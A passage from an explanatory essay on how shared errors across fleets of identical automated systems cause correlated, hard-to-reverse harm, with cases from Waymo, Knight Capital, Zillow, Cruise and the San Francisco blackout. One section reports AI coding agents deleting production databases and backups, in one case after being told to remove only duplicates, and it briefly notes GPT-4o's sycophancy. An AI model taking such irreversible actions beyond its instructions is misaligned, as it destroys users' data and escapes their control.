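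Waymo's clean record since March is still some evidence that the problem was fixed. An operator can show that a repair works only by running the repaired copies and waiting, and rarer errors require a longer wait. At 1.5 violations a week, a useless patch would have only a 5% chance of producing two weeks without a violation. Twenty weeks without one would be good evidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, so Waymo may well have solved the problem in Austin by then, if the district kept watching and issuing citations as before. But the company attributes the record to "significant improvements" in its cars' behaviour. If later updates made the difference, software can be corrected across the fleet, as the one-patch objection claims, but the correction took months and more than one patch.

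Waymo could have stopped most of the harm while it looked for a remedy. The Austin district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have cut the trigger rate in the formula for harmful events to almost nothing within a day, even if nobody knew the cause. Waymo declined, though a year later it did stop freeway driving while it worked on its remedy for closed lanes. Koopman thinks it should have treated stopped school buses as a situation its cars were not yet fit to handle. That seems reasonable when an error could kill a child, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of business each school day, and its passengers during those hours would have travelled some other way, probably with a human driver.

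### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo answered the criticism largely by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). He also said Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

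Waymo's crash record suggests that a city is safer with its cars than without them. By the company's own figures, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer, NPR reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety agrees that they crash less often, but warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the official crash databases make such comparisons difficult. A regulator that took every Waymo car off the road for passing stopped school buses might cause more injuries than it prevented.

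But, as with the closed freeway lanes, a crash rate is almost no use for judging an error that had caused no crashes. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses requires each group's number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped buses it met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. Peña's statement to KSAT gave no rate for either group. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board did look at how often human drivers pass school buses, so the company had at least tried to make the comparison.

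Koopman made a rough comparison from public figures. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while human drivers had about one for every 100 residents. This overstates the difference, because a robotaxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. NHTSA put Waymo's national mileage at about two million miles a week, which is 650 to 1,000 miles per car, depending on the fleet count used. If a private car covers about 230 miles a week, Waymo's rate per mile would be roughly three or four times the human rate. Most of the 24 violations also came before Waymo had finished the hotfix, so the count can't refute Peña's claim about the later software.

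Human drivers set a low standard. The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and it was the first to stop.

Even if Waymo's cars are now better than people at school buses, NHTSA can't tell from that comparison whether the recall remedy worked, because a car with a poor repair can still drive better than the average human. Nor can it learn much about the next update. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but Koopman points out that most of those miles were on earlier versions of the software. An error that first appeared in August could not have shown up in any of them. At two million miles a week, the cars had driven fewer than 20 million miles on the software deployed in mid-September by the time Waymo finished replacing it, so a good record over 100 million miles partly reflects software that the cars no longer use.

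## Irreversible physical and financial actions

An operator can patch a whole fleet to change how the copies behave from then on, but the patch can't undo harm they have already done. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus error, so it needed to do little more than update the software. If one of its cars had hit a child on the first day, the same update could not have undone the injury. How serious a shared error is therefore depends partly on how much of the damage people can undo.

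### What can be restored, at what cost and how soon

Most actions are only partly reversible. If a delivery robot leaves a pair of shoes on the pavement, it can go back for them an hour later for the price of a second trip. If it leaves a frozen meal there, the company can refund the customer but can't save the food. If the parcel contains insulin that someone needs tonight, a replacement tomorrow may be useless. The robot does the same thing each time, so judging how reversible its action is requires knowing what is in the parcel and how soon someone needs it.

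Deleted data can look lost and still be recoverable. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online platform for data courses, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code work on his cloud servers. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates. He told the agent to remove only the duplicates. The agent then unpacked an archive containing the old state file, which listed the real system, and ran a command that destroyed everything on the list.

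In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev explains that the command also deleted the automatic backups. Two and a half years of coursework would have been lost if Amazon's support staff had not found a copy that he couldn't see. They restored the data, which included one table of 1,943,200 rows, exactly 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev writes that he got everything back, but if the copy was the one made at 2 a.m., it can't have included anything that students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. The recovery also raised his cloud bill by about 10%, because he had paid for faster support.

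Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands unchecked. The agent seems to have been wrong about what the list contained, so this was probably not a specification error.

Two months later, another agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command removed the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". But Tom's Hardware later reported that the cloud provider, Railway, had restored the data, apparently in full, after first indicating that it couldn't.

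Railway already gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command through the interface meant for other programs, where deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since added the 48-hour delay there too. This change made the same command much less dangerous without changing the agent.

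A delay like this requires storage, and it helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers noticed quickly because the service stopped. If an agent deleted a table that people consult once a quarter, probably no one would notice within the 48 hours.

### Why waiting to learn has value

In the 1970s, economists worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision, mostly with wild land in mind. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir this year or wait. If it waits, it can still build later, but if it builds, it can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that waiting therefore has extra value whenever the government can expect to learn more about what the valley is worth. Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility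 effect.

Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting can have this extra value even for a decision-maker that isn't averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes.

A fleet operator makes the same kind of choice when it decides how many copies may take an irreversible action before anyone has seen the result. Suppose it has 1,000 copies and there is a 10% chance that their shared software has a hidden flaw. Each copy gains 10 if the software is sound and loses 80 for good if it is flawed. If all of them act at once, the expected result is

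1,000 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80) = 1,000

Now suppose the operator tries one copy first, and lets the other 999 act only if that copy succeeds. The first copy is worth 1 on average. The later gains come with probability 0.9, and the operator discounts them by 5% because they arrive late:

1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 999 × 10 ≈ 8,542

Trying one copy first reduces the expected loss due to a flaw from 8,000 to 8, while the delay adds a loss of about 450. If all 1,000 copies act at once, the operator still learns about the flaw, but only after every copy has acted.

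The advantage depends on how much of the loss the operator can recover. The table repeats the calculation for different recovery rates, with repair costs included in the loss.

| Share of a flawed copy's loss that the operator recovers | All at once | One copy first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 8,542 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8,546 |
| 90% | 8,200 | 8,550 |
| 100% | 9,000 | 8,550 |

With full recovery, the operator should release every copy immediately, because the trial takes time and prevents no lasting loss. The two methods are equally good when a flawed copy's final loss is 4.5, or about 6% of the original 80. By this arithmetic, an operator that can undo 95% of the damage should still release every copy at once, since the threshold is slightly more than 94%.

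The value of the trial also depends on the copies sharing the flaw. If each copy had a separate 10% chance of a flaw, the operator would learn nothing about the other 999 from the first copy's success. Acting at once would still be worth 1,000 on average, and waiting would be worth only 950. Correlation therefore matters even to an operator that cares only about averages. If there is time to try one copy first, a shared flaw is better than separate ones, which supports the objection that engineers can fix a shared error everywhere.

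Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. Here it is 8,542 − 950, or about 7,592. An operator choosing between the two plans needs the other measure, the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for investments. This is the net value of waiting, after subtracting what would be lost by delaying even if nobody learned anything. Here it is 8,542 − 1,000, or about 7,542.

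### When a trial is worth less

The example assumes that one trial always reveals the flaw. If a flawed copy instead has only a 2% chance of showing its flaw during the trial, and the loss is otherwise discovered after the full release, trying one copy first is worth about 1,100, barely more than acting without a trial. As in other staged rollouts, a trial can be too small to show the flaw. The best trial size here is about 145 copies, which makes the plan worth about 7,100.

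The right choice also depends on how likely a flaw is. If the chance is below about 0.6%, the delay costs more than the trial saves, even when the loss is permanent. At 20%, acting all at once loses 8,000 on average, while trying one copy first gains about 7,600, so a trial can justify a project that a sensible operator would otherwise give up.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, and the loss may be far more than 5%. A competitor could take the market, or patients could die while a hospital tests a system that would have saved them. In the example, the delay would have to destroy nearly 89% of the later gains before acting at once became the better plan, but this threshold would be much lower if the possible loss from acting at once were smaller.

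### Why guarantees for learning systems need recoverable mistakes

A similar problem arises when a system learns from its own mistakes. In online learning, a program makes a series of decisions and uses the results to improve. Researchers measure its performance by its regret, which is how much less it earns than some good policy would have in the same situations. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per decision falls towards zero, but the total can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A robot that wastes 100 of its first 10,000 deliveries and 1,000 of its first million has cut its average from 1% to 0.1%.

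This guarantee is useful for parcels, because a wasted delivery doesn't prevent the next one, but it is no use if one of those thousand mistakes kills someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try everything and see what works. The proofs therefore assume that the effects of every action fade or can be repaired, or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. Benchmarks depend on the same kind of reset.

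Plaut and colleagues replace the sum of payoffs with a product. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it over all T steps is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Suppose an agent's risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Its average risk over 999 steps is about 0.65% and keeps falling, so by the usual standard the agent is learning well, but its chance of getting through all 999 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000, or one in a thousand.

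An agent that can learn only by acting can't find out whether an untried action is harmless or disastrous without risking disaster. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and require total regret to approach zero.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. Roughly, if the right action can change unpredictably from one kind of situation to the next, an agent that seldom asks will have to guess.

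They also prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a family that an ordinary online learner could learn in a setting with no risk of catastrophe, the agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Suppose the mentor leaves insulin on a porch only when the temperature is below some limit. A robot that has seen the mentor leave it at 12 °C and take it back at 30 °C needs to ask only about temperatures in between, and each answer narrows that range. The guarantee holds here as long as nobody chooses the exact temperatures to trick the robot.

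The guarantee holds only if the agent is designed to learn the sort of policy the mentor follows. If the mentor's decision also depends on whether the porch faces south, the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that looks only for a temperature limit. The proof also requires that an action the mentor takes in one situation be nearly as safe in a similar one. Because regret is measured against the mentor, the agent inherits the mentor's errors, as the Waymo car did when its remote assistant was wrong about a school bus.

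This approach offers some protection against specification errors because the agent decides when to ask by comparing situations, without using a reward. A robot that has asked only about open porches would ask about a locked gate even if its original objective favoured the pavement. But the approach protects a fleet only if the copies ask before they act, and one mentor would not be enough for a thousand robots at locked gates on the same morning.

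### Low stakes for one copy and high stakes for a fleet

Retraining can still correct an agent that makes mistakes if no small group of mistakes matters much. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes when people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He defines this with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the total value. The second, k, is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to come within

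O(ρk√T)

of the value that a well-aligned model would achieve over T decisions. The O means "up to a constant factor". The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

The latency k grows with the number of copies. Suppose a robot makes 30 deliveries a day, a spoiled parcel costs $50, and retraining takes a week. One robot can do at most 30 × 7 × $50 = $10,500 of damage before it is retrained. If all the decisions of a 4,000-robot fleet form one sequence, the limit is $42 million. Actual losses would be lower, because no robot would spoil every parcel. But a decision that is low-stakes when one copy makes it can become high-stakes when thousands of copies make it in the same week, even though each loss is small.

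Christiano argues that when stakes are low, developers no longer have to foresee every strange situation, because the model can adapt after meeting it. But developers still need a good objective. If the delivery company keeps retraining its robots with the faulty clock, the robots will get better at dropping parcels. The mathematical bound also holds only for a simple class of learning problems, and Christiano argues less formally that neural networks would behave similarly.

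One commenter on the post thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is a reason to doubt this, because OpenAI had trained the model on the wrong signal, even though it could quickly undo the update.

Christiano also warns that many reversible decisions can add up to serious harm. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, a situation may get worse in thousands of small steps, each of which they could have undone if they had known it needed to be reversed.

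### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm that buys a share by mistake can sell it again a minute later, but a mistaken purchase of many shares is harder to reverse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes such a case in 2012 at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

Knight had written new software for a trading programme that opened on 1 August. From 27 July it installed the code on its eight order-routing servers in stages, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with this flag arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

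Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares bought so that it could stop when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without testing Power Peg again, so it no longer stopped. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

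Knight Capital lost over $460 million getting rid of its unwanted positions, or about $1.16 for every share traded. Its own orders had moved the prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. The cost rose faster than the number of errors because a mistaken purchase is much more expensive to reverse when the firm has to reverse millions at once.

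Knight's loss resulted from a faulty deployment and involved no AI model or badly chosen objective. The damage came from the one server whose software differed from that of the other seven, which worked, so the case does not show that identical copies fail together. It bears on irreversible actions mainly because of what Knight's staff did next.

Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers. This kind of repair worked for OpenAI when it went back to an older GPT-4o, but Knight's old code contained Power Peg, so the rollback let the same fault run on all eight servers. The SEC does not say how much this added to the loss. A fleet-wide repair can make every copy wrong if engineers haven't understood the error, and Knight's engineers were trying to understand it while the company lost an average of $10 million a minute.

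Disconnecting the order router first would have been much easier to undo. Knight would have lost some business until it reconnected the router. But the firm had no procedure for halting the router and no written guidance on when to do so. An account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

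Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not review more broadly how it prevented erroneous orders. A small failure gives an operator the opportunity for learning that Arrow and Fisher describe, but Knight learned too little from this one to prevent a loss sixty times larger.

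### Zillow's houses

Knight's mistake lasted less than an hour, but Zillow, a US property website, made its mistakes over months because it couldn't be sure it had paid too much for a house until the house sold. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, which meant forecasting prices three to six months ahead, according to a company shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire.

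In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes, about 105 a day, and sold 3,036 (RealTrends, 2021). Zillow would have had to wait three months to learn from the resale of a home bought on 1 July whether it had paid too much, and by then it had bought more than 9,000 others. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

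The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought in the quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the overpayment was around 8%. If Zillow's forecasts had been wrong by $40,000 in either direction, independently for each home, the bargains would have offset most of the overpayments, and the total for 9,680 homes would typically have been off by only about $4 million.

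Two other effects may have enlarged the loss. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a buyer can overpay on average even if its forecasts are right on average. A write-down also counts the losses on homes worth less than they cost, without subtracting the gains on homes worth more. Still, Zillow blamed unpredictable prices, and a turn in the housing market affects thousands of forecasts at once.

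This was probably a forecasting error rather than a specification error. Zillow wanted to buy homes at prices that would let it resell them without a loss, and nothing in its results suggests that it gave its software a different goal. The results also don't explain how far staff adjusted the software's prices. The case is better evidence about what happens when a company uses one pricing process to make thousands of commitments before it knows how the first ones turned out.

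Zillow could reverse its purchases by selling the homes, but not cheaply or quickly. It expected to take several quarters to close the business and to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Since it had stopped making new offers in October, it had presumably already agreed to buy these homes, and recognising the error did not release it from the contracts. With $3.2 billion in cash and investments, Zillow could absorb the loss and continue running its website.

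### The Cruise car that pulled over

Physical injuries can be much harder to undo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* gives the distance as 20 feet.

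Cruise had designed its cars to either stay where they were or leave the traffic lane after a collision, depending on its type, to reduce danger and disruption. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. At least part of the fault was therefore in how the software recognised the collision. It is harder to say whether its priorities were also wrong. Clearing the lane after a minor bump is sensible in most cases, but here it made the injury worse because a person was under the car.

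If the car had stayed put, it could still have pulled over a few minutes later, after someone had looked underneath. Suppose that blocking the lane does 1 unit of harm, including the risk that another vehicle hits the car, and that moving with a person underneath does 10,000. The car should then wait if the chance that someone is there is greater than one in 10,000. This calculation would not have helped if the software had put the chance of anything being in front of the car close to zero. To guard against that, engineers would have to make the car wait after any collision it might have misclassified.

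All 950 units of driving software that Cruise recalled had the defect, but the cars were unlikely to fail together because its trigger was rare and scattered. The company called the collision a "singular incident" and estimated that a similar one with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet 24 days after the collision and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. The objection that one patch can repair every copy is therefore right for anyone who might have been hit later.

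Trying one car first would not have prevented the injury. A car that drives 1,000 miles a week, about as much as a Waymo, would take 190 years to cover 10 million miles, while a fleet of 950 would take less than 11 weeks. The affected software dated back to October 2021, and Cruise had not noticed the problem in nearly two years of use on the road. Cruise spent three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to reach its estimate. It could have run such simulations before the collision, but only if someone had thought of a person lying on the ground in front of the car.

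## Why simultaneous failures overload recovery

Many errors do serious harm only if nobody deals with them in time. A driverless car that stops in the road because its software can't determine how to proceed causes little trouble if someone responds within seconds, but it may hold up an ambulance if help takes twenty minutes. Operators can usually respond quickly because their cars seldom need help at the same moment, but a shared error can leave hundreds of them needing it at once. Each further failure then does more harm than the last, so correlated failures do more total harm than the same number spread over time.

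### A queue that outlasts its cause

Suppose an operator's staff can answer 600 requests for help an hour and usually receive 300. A shared error then raises demand to 3,000 an hour for two hours. The staff answer 1,200 of the 6,000 requests and leave 4,800 waiting. Once demand is back to normal, they have only 300 answers an hour to spare, so the backlog takes 16 hours to clear. In general,

hours to clear = length of surge × (surge rate − capacity) / (capacity − normal rate)

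If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, someone who asks at the end of the surge waits eight hours. Another 4,800 requests unrelated to the error arrive while the staff are catching up, and these have to wait too. The average wait over all 10,800 requests is four hours.

The surge added 5,400 requests to the normal load. If they had arrived evenly over the same 18 hours, total demand would have been exactly 600 an hour. The staff would have been fully occupied, but no backlog would have built up.

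Large operators have good reason to employ fewer staff per car than small ones. Suppose each car needs a person's attention 1% of the time. With 100 cars, one needs help on average, and four staff are nearly always enough. With 2,500 cars, 25 need help on average, and 40 staff are nearly always enough if the requests are independent. The larger operator therefore needs one person for every 62 cars, compared with one for every 25 at the smaller operator, but it loses this advantage when all the cars need help at once.

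### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

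Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

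Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though some had other causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so the SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops rather than cars.

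The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone for Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, describes 31 calls they made to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The fire department also received 58% more calls than on an average day, so the people who might have moved the cars were busier than usual.

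SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents, but says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. It had already seen the telephone problem one afternoon in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

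### Why the requests piled up

Early reports suggested that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeats this explanation. Waymo's filing instead gives the number of requests as the cause. Lost connections may have contributed, but requests that never reached the staff could not have added to their backlog.

The number of dark signals doesn't fully explain the backlog. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 people on duty at any time to help its whole fleet. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer, the total would have been 117 hours of work, or an hour and 40 minutes for 70 people. The requests must have arrived very close together, taken much longer to answer, or included many unrelated to dark signals.

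Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also create "spiraling delays". He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may need help too. If each request waiting in the invented queue led to one new request every ten hours, the 4,800 waiting at the end of the surge would produce 480 more an hour. The staff have spare capacity to answer only 300 an hour, so the queue would keep growing after the original cause had gone.

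### A rule that was right for one car

Asking for confirmation makes sense for a single car. Suppose the car has a 1% chance of making a mistake that an assistant would catch. The mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, and each minute of blocking the junction does one unit. Asking then prevents 10 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the answer comes within ten minutes, as it usually does. But when hundreds of cars ask at once, the wait can exceed ten minutes, and asking then does more harm than it prevents.

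How long a car waits for an answer depends on how many other cars are requesting one, which it can't determine from the junction in front of it. Its own request also makes the others wait longer, and a rule written for one car doesn't account for that delay.

Waymo wanted its cars to cross junctions safely without blocking the streets, but its rule prioritized getting confirmation, however long the answer took. This specification error did little harm until many cars followed the rule at once. Waymo came close to acknowledging this when it explained that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current scale.

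This seems to be both a staffing failure and a specification error. The same rule would have worked with enough assistants, but a rule that makes a car wait for help should also cover what happens if help doesn't come, and the rule Waymo described had no time limit.

A taxi driver who reaches a traffic signal that has lost power doesn't have to ask anyone how to proceed. Elon Musk said the outage had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, which had human drivers on board in San Francisco. Recovery capacity grows with the size of such a fleet, because every new car comes with someone who can deal with its problems.

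### Reducing the queue

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and the company can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The invented queue gives an idea of how much different changes might help.

| Change | Requests waiting after the surge | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 16 |
| Twice as many staff | 3,600 | 4 |
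| Operator stops the surge after 15 minutes | 600 | 2 |
| Cars send 80% fewer requests during the surge | 0 | 0 |

Preventing requests works best here, but it removes a human check from thousands of crossings. If the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, every car may drive into it without human confirmation. A stalled car is usually easier to deal with than a collision. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human intervention would make the cars safer. That depends on how often assistants prevent a car from making a mistake.

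In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff. She and Koopman both argued that operators should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman described the blackout as a warning of what could happen in an earthquake.

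A California bill, SB 1246, would require at least one remote assistant or driver for every three driverless passenger cars, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Waymo had 70 people for a fleet of more than 2,500, or about one for every 36 cars. Under the bill, it would have needed more than 800. That many people could probably have handled the blackout, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

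### What regulators did afterwards

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that address several of the problems San Francisco had described. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), operators must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close off an area, operators have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. They must also report immobilised cars, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet where public safety requires it. The announcement doesn't mention the blackout, and some of the rules take effect later than others.

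The next overload came on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people gathered in San Francisco for the fireworks. Waymo's cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of battery as they idled and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor told the state in a letter that the controls first responders use to move the cars by hand had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). Waymo had prepared its cars for another blackout, but marking a region as blacked out doesn't help in a crowd when the lights are working. The city's transit agency also apologised for its own failures that night, so the cars were not the only cause of the trouble.

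Six weeks later, CPUC staff approved Waymo's plans to expand into more of California. They had asked Waymo how it protected passengers during major disruptions and found its answer "responsive", according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). "Responsive" means that Waymo had supplied the information, not that the staff had tested whether its measures would work. San Diego's transit agency, citing the blackout, had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled that this wasn't a valid ground for protest because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, deals with matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, but its list of issues does not include stalled cars.

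### Insurance when the claims arrive together

Insurance provides money for recovery, but covering more customers spreads the risk only if they don't all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year because of a faulty AI system. In an ordinary year, the insurer expects about 100 claims, costing $10 million. But if every business uses the same model and it fails everywhere, the insurer receives 10,000 claims totaling $1 billion. Premiums of $10 million a year would take a century to cover that amount, and staff who normally settle 100 claims a year would take just as long to settle them all.

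Some insurers seem worried about simultaneous AI failures. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would cover claims from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of around $400 million at one company, but couldn't absorb thousands of losses caused at once by the same fault. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes "systemic, correlated losses" as a leading concern in the industry.

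In 2026 insurers began moving the exclusions from proposals towards ordinary contracts. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* predicted that many insurers would add them at renewal, and reported that insurers were also moving to cap coverage of AI losses under cybersecurity policies. Courts had not yet settled how broadly the exclusions would apply.

Fear of simultaneous losses explains only part of this retreat. The lawsuits PYMNTS lists concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and such claims can be expensive even one at a time. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* considers lack of information the most basic problem, because insurers can't see which models their customers use or how they control them. This also makes correlation harder to manage, since an insurer that doesn't know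 which customers share a model can't limit how many of them it covers. The exclusions are good evidence that insurers find AI risks hard to price, but they don't show how likely thousands of customers are to suffer a loss together.

### When similar models sell together

In a financial market, buyers play the role of the staff who answer requests. A fund can sell shares quickly only if someone buys them, and the price falls if too many funds try to sell at once. Knight Capital's faulty server moved prices against the firm in this way, but many separate firms can have the same effect if their models produce sell signals at the same time.

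Suppose every $100 million of sales lowers a share's price by 1%. A fund that sells $50 million worth pushes the price down by 0.5%, so it receives on average 0.25% less than the starting price and loses $125,000. If twenty funds do this at separate times and the price recovers in between, they lose $2.5 million in total. If similar models make all twenty sell at once, the price falls by 10%. The funds then receive 5% less on average and lose $50 million, twenty times as much for the same sales. The fall may also prompt other models to sell.

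The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), its report on AI in the financial system, that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The committee was describing a possible effect of wider AI use, and did not attribute any past market fall to similar AI models.

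Spiro found that three language models' forecasting errors were highly correlated, which makes the committee's concern more plausible, but funds with the same forecast may still trade differently. A pension fund may keep a share that a fund with borrowed money has to sell, and a fund that doesn't own the share may buy it once the price has fallen. To estimate the danger, a central bank would need to know what the funds hold and how much they have borrowed, as well as which models they use.

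## What tests miss and what they would have to measure

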